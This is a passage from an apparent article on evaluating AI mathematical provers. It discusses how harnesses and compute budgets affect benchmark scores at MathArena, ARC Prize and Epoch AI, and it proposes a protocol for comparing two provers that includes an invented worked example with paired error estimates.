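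Since August 2026, MathArena has run each model in its recommended harness, such as Codex for GPT-6 Astra. This is closer to how people use the models, but each score now measures the model and harness together. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the choice of harness had little effect on overall performance. That probably holds better for final answers than for Lean proofs, where Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in h1 than in Claude Code.

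ARC Prize tests models on abstract puzzles rather than mathematics, but its plots are the closest thing to public budget curves. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task, with lines joining one model's results at several reasoning levels. Tasks that a model didn't finish count as wrong. If a reasoning level is missing, ARC Prize promises to say so and explain why. The leaderboard's main weakness is that ARC Prize runs each test only once, so a small bend in a line could be chance. Choosing a reasoning level also doesn't fix the cost, which is known only after the run, so a reader comparing two models at equal cost has to interpolate between points.

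Epoch AI has sometimes had to test models without seeing how much compute they used. It ran GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy by hand in their web apps because none of them had an interface for automated testing. xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy as several agents that work in parallel and compare their outputs, but a user of the app can't tell how much compute that takes. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports results from manual testing on all of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, also run by hand, scored 31%, up from the previous record of 19%. Without a token count or a cost, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from extra compute.

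The hand-run test was still useful for checking whether OpenAI's access to some of the problems had inflated the score. There was no sign that it had, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and only five of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

FrontierMath Erdős is much more open. Epoch AI publishes the code, the full list of problems, and the cost and working time of each solution. Its results page also links to proofs and transcripts where they are public. The benchmark lacks a range of budgets and repeated runs under the same rules.

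### A protocol for comparing two provers

Suppose a developer has built prover B and wants to know whether it is better than an older prover, A.

1. **Fix the model.** Run both provers on the same version of the same model, at the same effort setting. If one of them needs its own specially trained model, the test compares whole systems and can't isolate the method.
2. **Fix the problems and the rules.** Choose the list before seeing any results, and decide in advance when a server failure justifies a rerun.
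3. **Choose a unit.** With one model, it is enough to price all tokens from one dated list. Include every call that plans, judges or summarizes, and add the cost of running Lean if it is large.
4. **Cover a wide range of budgets.** A factor of 100 is a reasonable minimum. Runs at the largest budget also give the results for smaller ones if the software logs the spending at each success. A few separate runs at small budgets will show whether the model paces itself.
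5. **Count the failures.** Timeouts and crashes stay in the total unless the rules from step 2 allow a rerun.
6. **Repeat the runs.** Report the average of at least three or four, and not the best.
7. **Report two results, each with its uncertainty.** These are the difference in success at a matched budget and the compute-equivalent gain.

Here is an invented example with 200 problems and, for simplicity, one run of each prover.

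| Budget per problem | Prover A | Prover B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 28% | 30% |
| $1 | 40% | 48% |
| $10 | 52% | 62% |

At $1, B leads A by 8 points. A gains 12 points between $1 and $10, so it would need about 10^(8/12) = 4.6 times the budget to reach B's 48%. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore about 4.6 at $1, but only about 1.5 at $0.10. A never reaches 62% in this table, so the developer would have to run A with more than $10 to find the gain at $10.

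The uncertainty depends on how often the two provers disagree. Suppose that at $1, B solved 30 problems that A missed, and A solved 14 that B missed. The standard error of the difference is then

√(30 + 14 − 16²/200) / 200 = 3.3 percentage points,

where 16 is B's lead in problems. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of problems would widen the interval to between −1.7 and 17.7 points, and B's advantage would no longer be clear. Balunovic and colleagues use a paired test to rank models for a similar reason.

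If we treat A's curve as exact, the compute-equivalent gain ranges from 1.4 to more than 10. The upper end is open because A doesn't reach 54.4% at any budget in the table. B is probably better, but 200 problems are too few to tell whether it saves about a quarter of the compute or more than nine-tenths.

A more careful interval also allows for error in A's curve. The developer draws 200 problems at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both results. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from a few thousand such draws. Each draw should keep all runs of a problem together, since they share its difficulty.

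### Objections and partial disclosure

Full curves are expensive. Running both provers in this example four times could cost up to 2 × 4 × 200 × $10 = $16,000. Dekoninck and colleagues skipped the July 2026 edition of their final-answer benchmark for lack of funds, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that evaluation costs burden small academic groups.

A developer can save money by continuing only a random sample of the unsolved problems. After $1 per problem, A has 120 problems left. Continuing 50 of those attempts to $10 each adds at most $450, compared with $1,080 for all 120. If ten of the 50 succeed, then about 24 of the 120 would have, which puts A at roughly 52%, with an added standard error of about 2.6 points from the sampling. A developer who can't afford that can publish how much each existing success cost, which takes almost no extra money.

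The secrecy of AI companies is harder to overcome, because exact chip-hours might reveal a model's size or running cost. Retail prices avoid this problem because they are already public, and ARC Prize uses them instead of a provider's internal costs.

An unreleased model has no retail price, but its developer could still publish how many tokens it uses per problem relative to the previous system, such as eight times as many. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points, an eightfold increase accounts for about 9 points, and readers could attribute the rest of the gain to other causes. Publishing the number of problems tried and the number of attempts would reveal almost nothing about how a model works, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit them. When a model is available only through an app, testers can at least record the date, the subscription price and how long each answer took.

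Dollar figures also go out of date as prices change. The harness for FrontierMath Erdős priced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. By September 9, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it at $4 and $20. An attempt with 10 million uncached input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $80 at the first prices and $60 at the second.

Token counts by type solve most of this. They should separate cache writes from cache reads, since Artificial Analysis reports a 25% premium for writes and a 90% discount for reads on GPT-6 Astra. If a developer publishes only a dollar total, the date still helps, but old prices are hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues had to recover them from archived web pages, many of which failed to load. They found no historical prices for cached tokens, so they used current ones.

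A single cap can hide what a well-funded user could achieve. A mathematician who needs a proof may be willing to pay $1,888 for ProofCouncil's nine answers, but a test with a $36 limit would not show that result. FrontierMath Erdős has the same limitation, since GPT-6 Astra solved three more conjectures with larger budgets.

This is a good reason to publish expensive attempts too, separately from the capped ones, as Epoch AI does. Readers can then see both the score at a fixed budget and what additional spending achieved. If nobody can pay for the larger runs, it still helps to state how close the successful attempts came to the limit. Astra's two benchmark solutions each used more than 70% of the limit, which suggested that a higher limit might produce more solutions.
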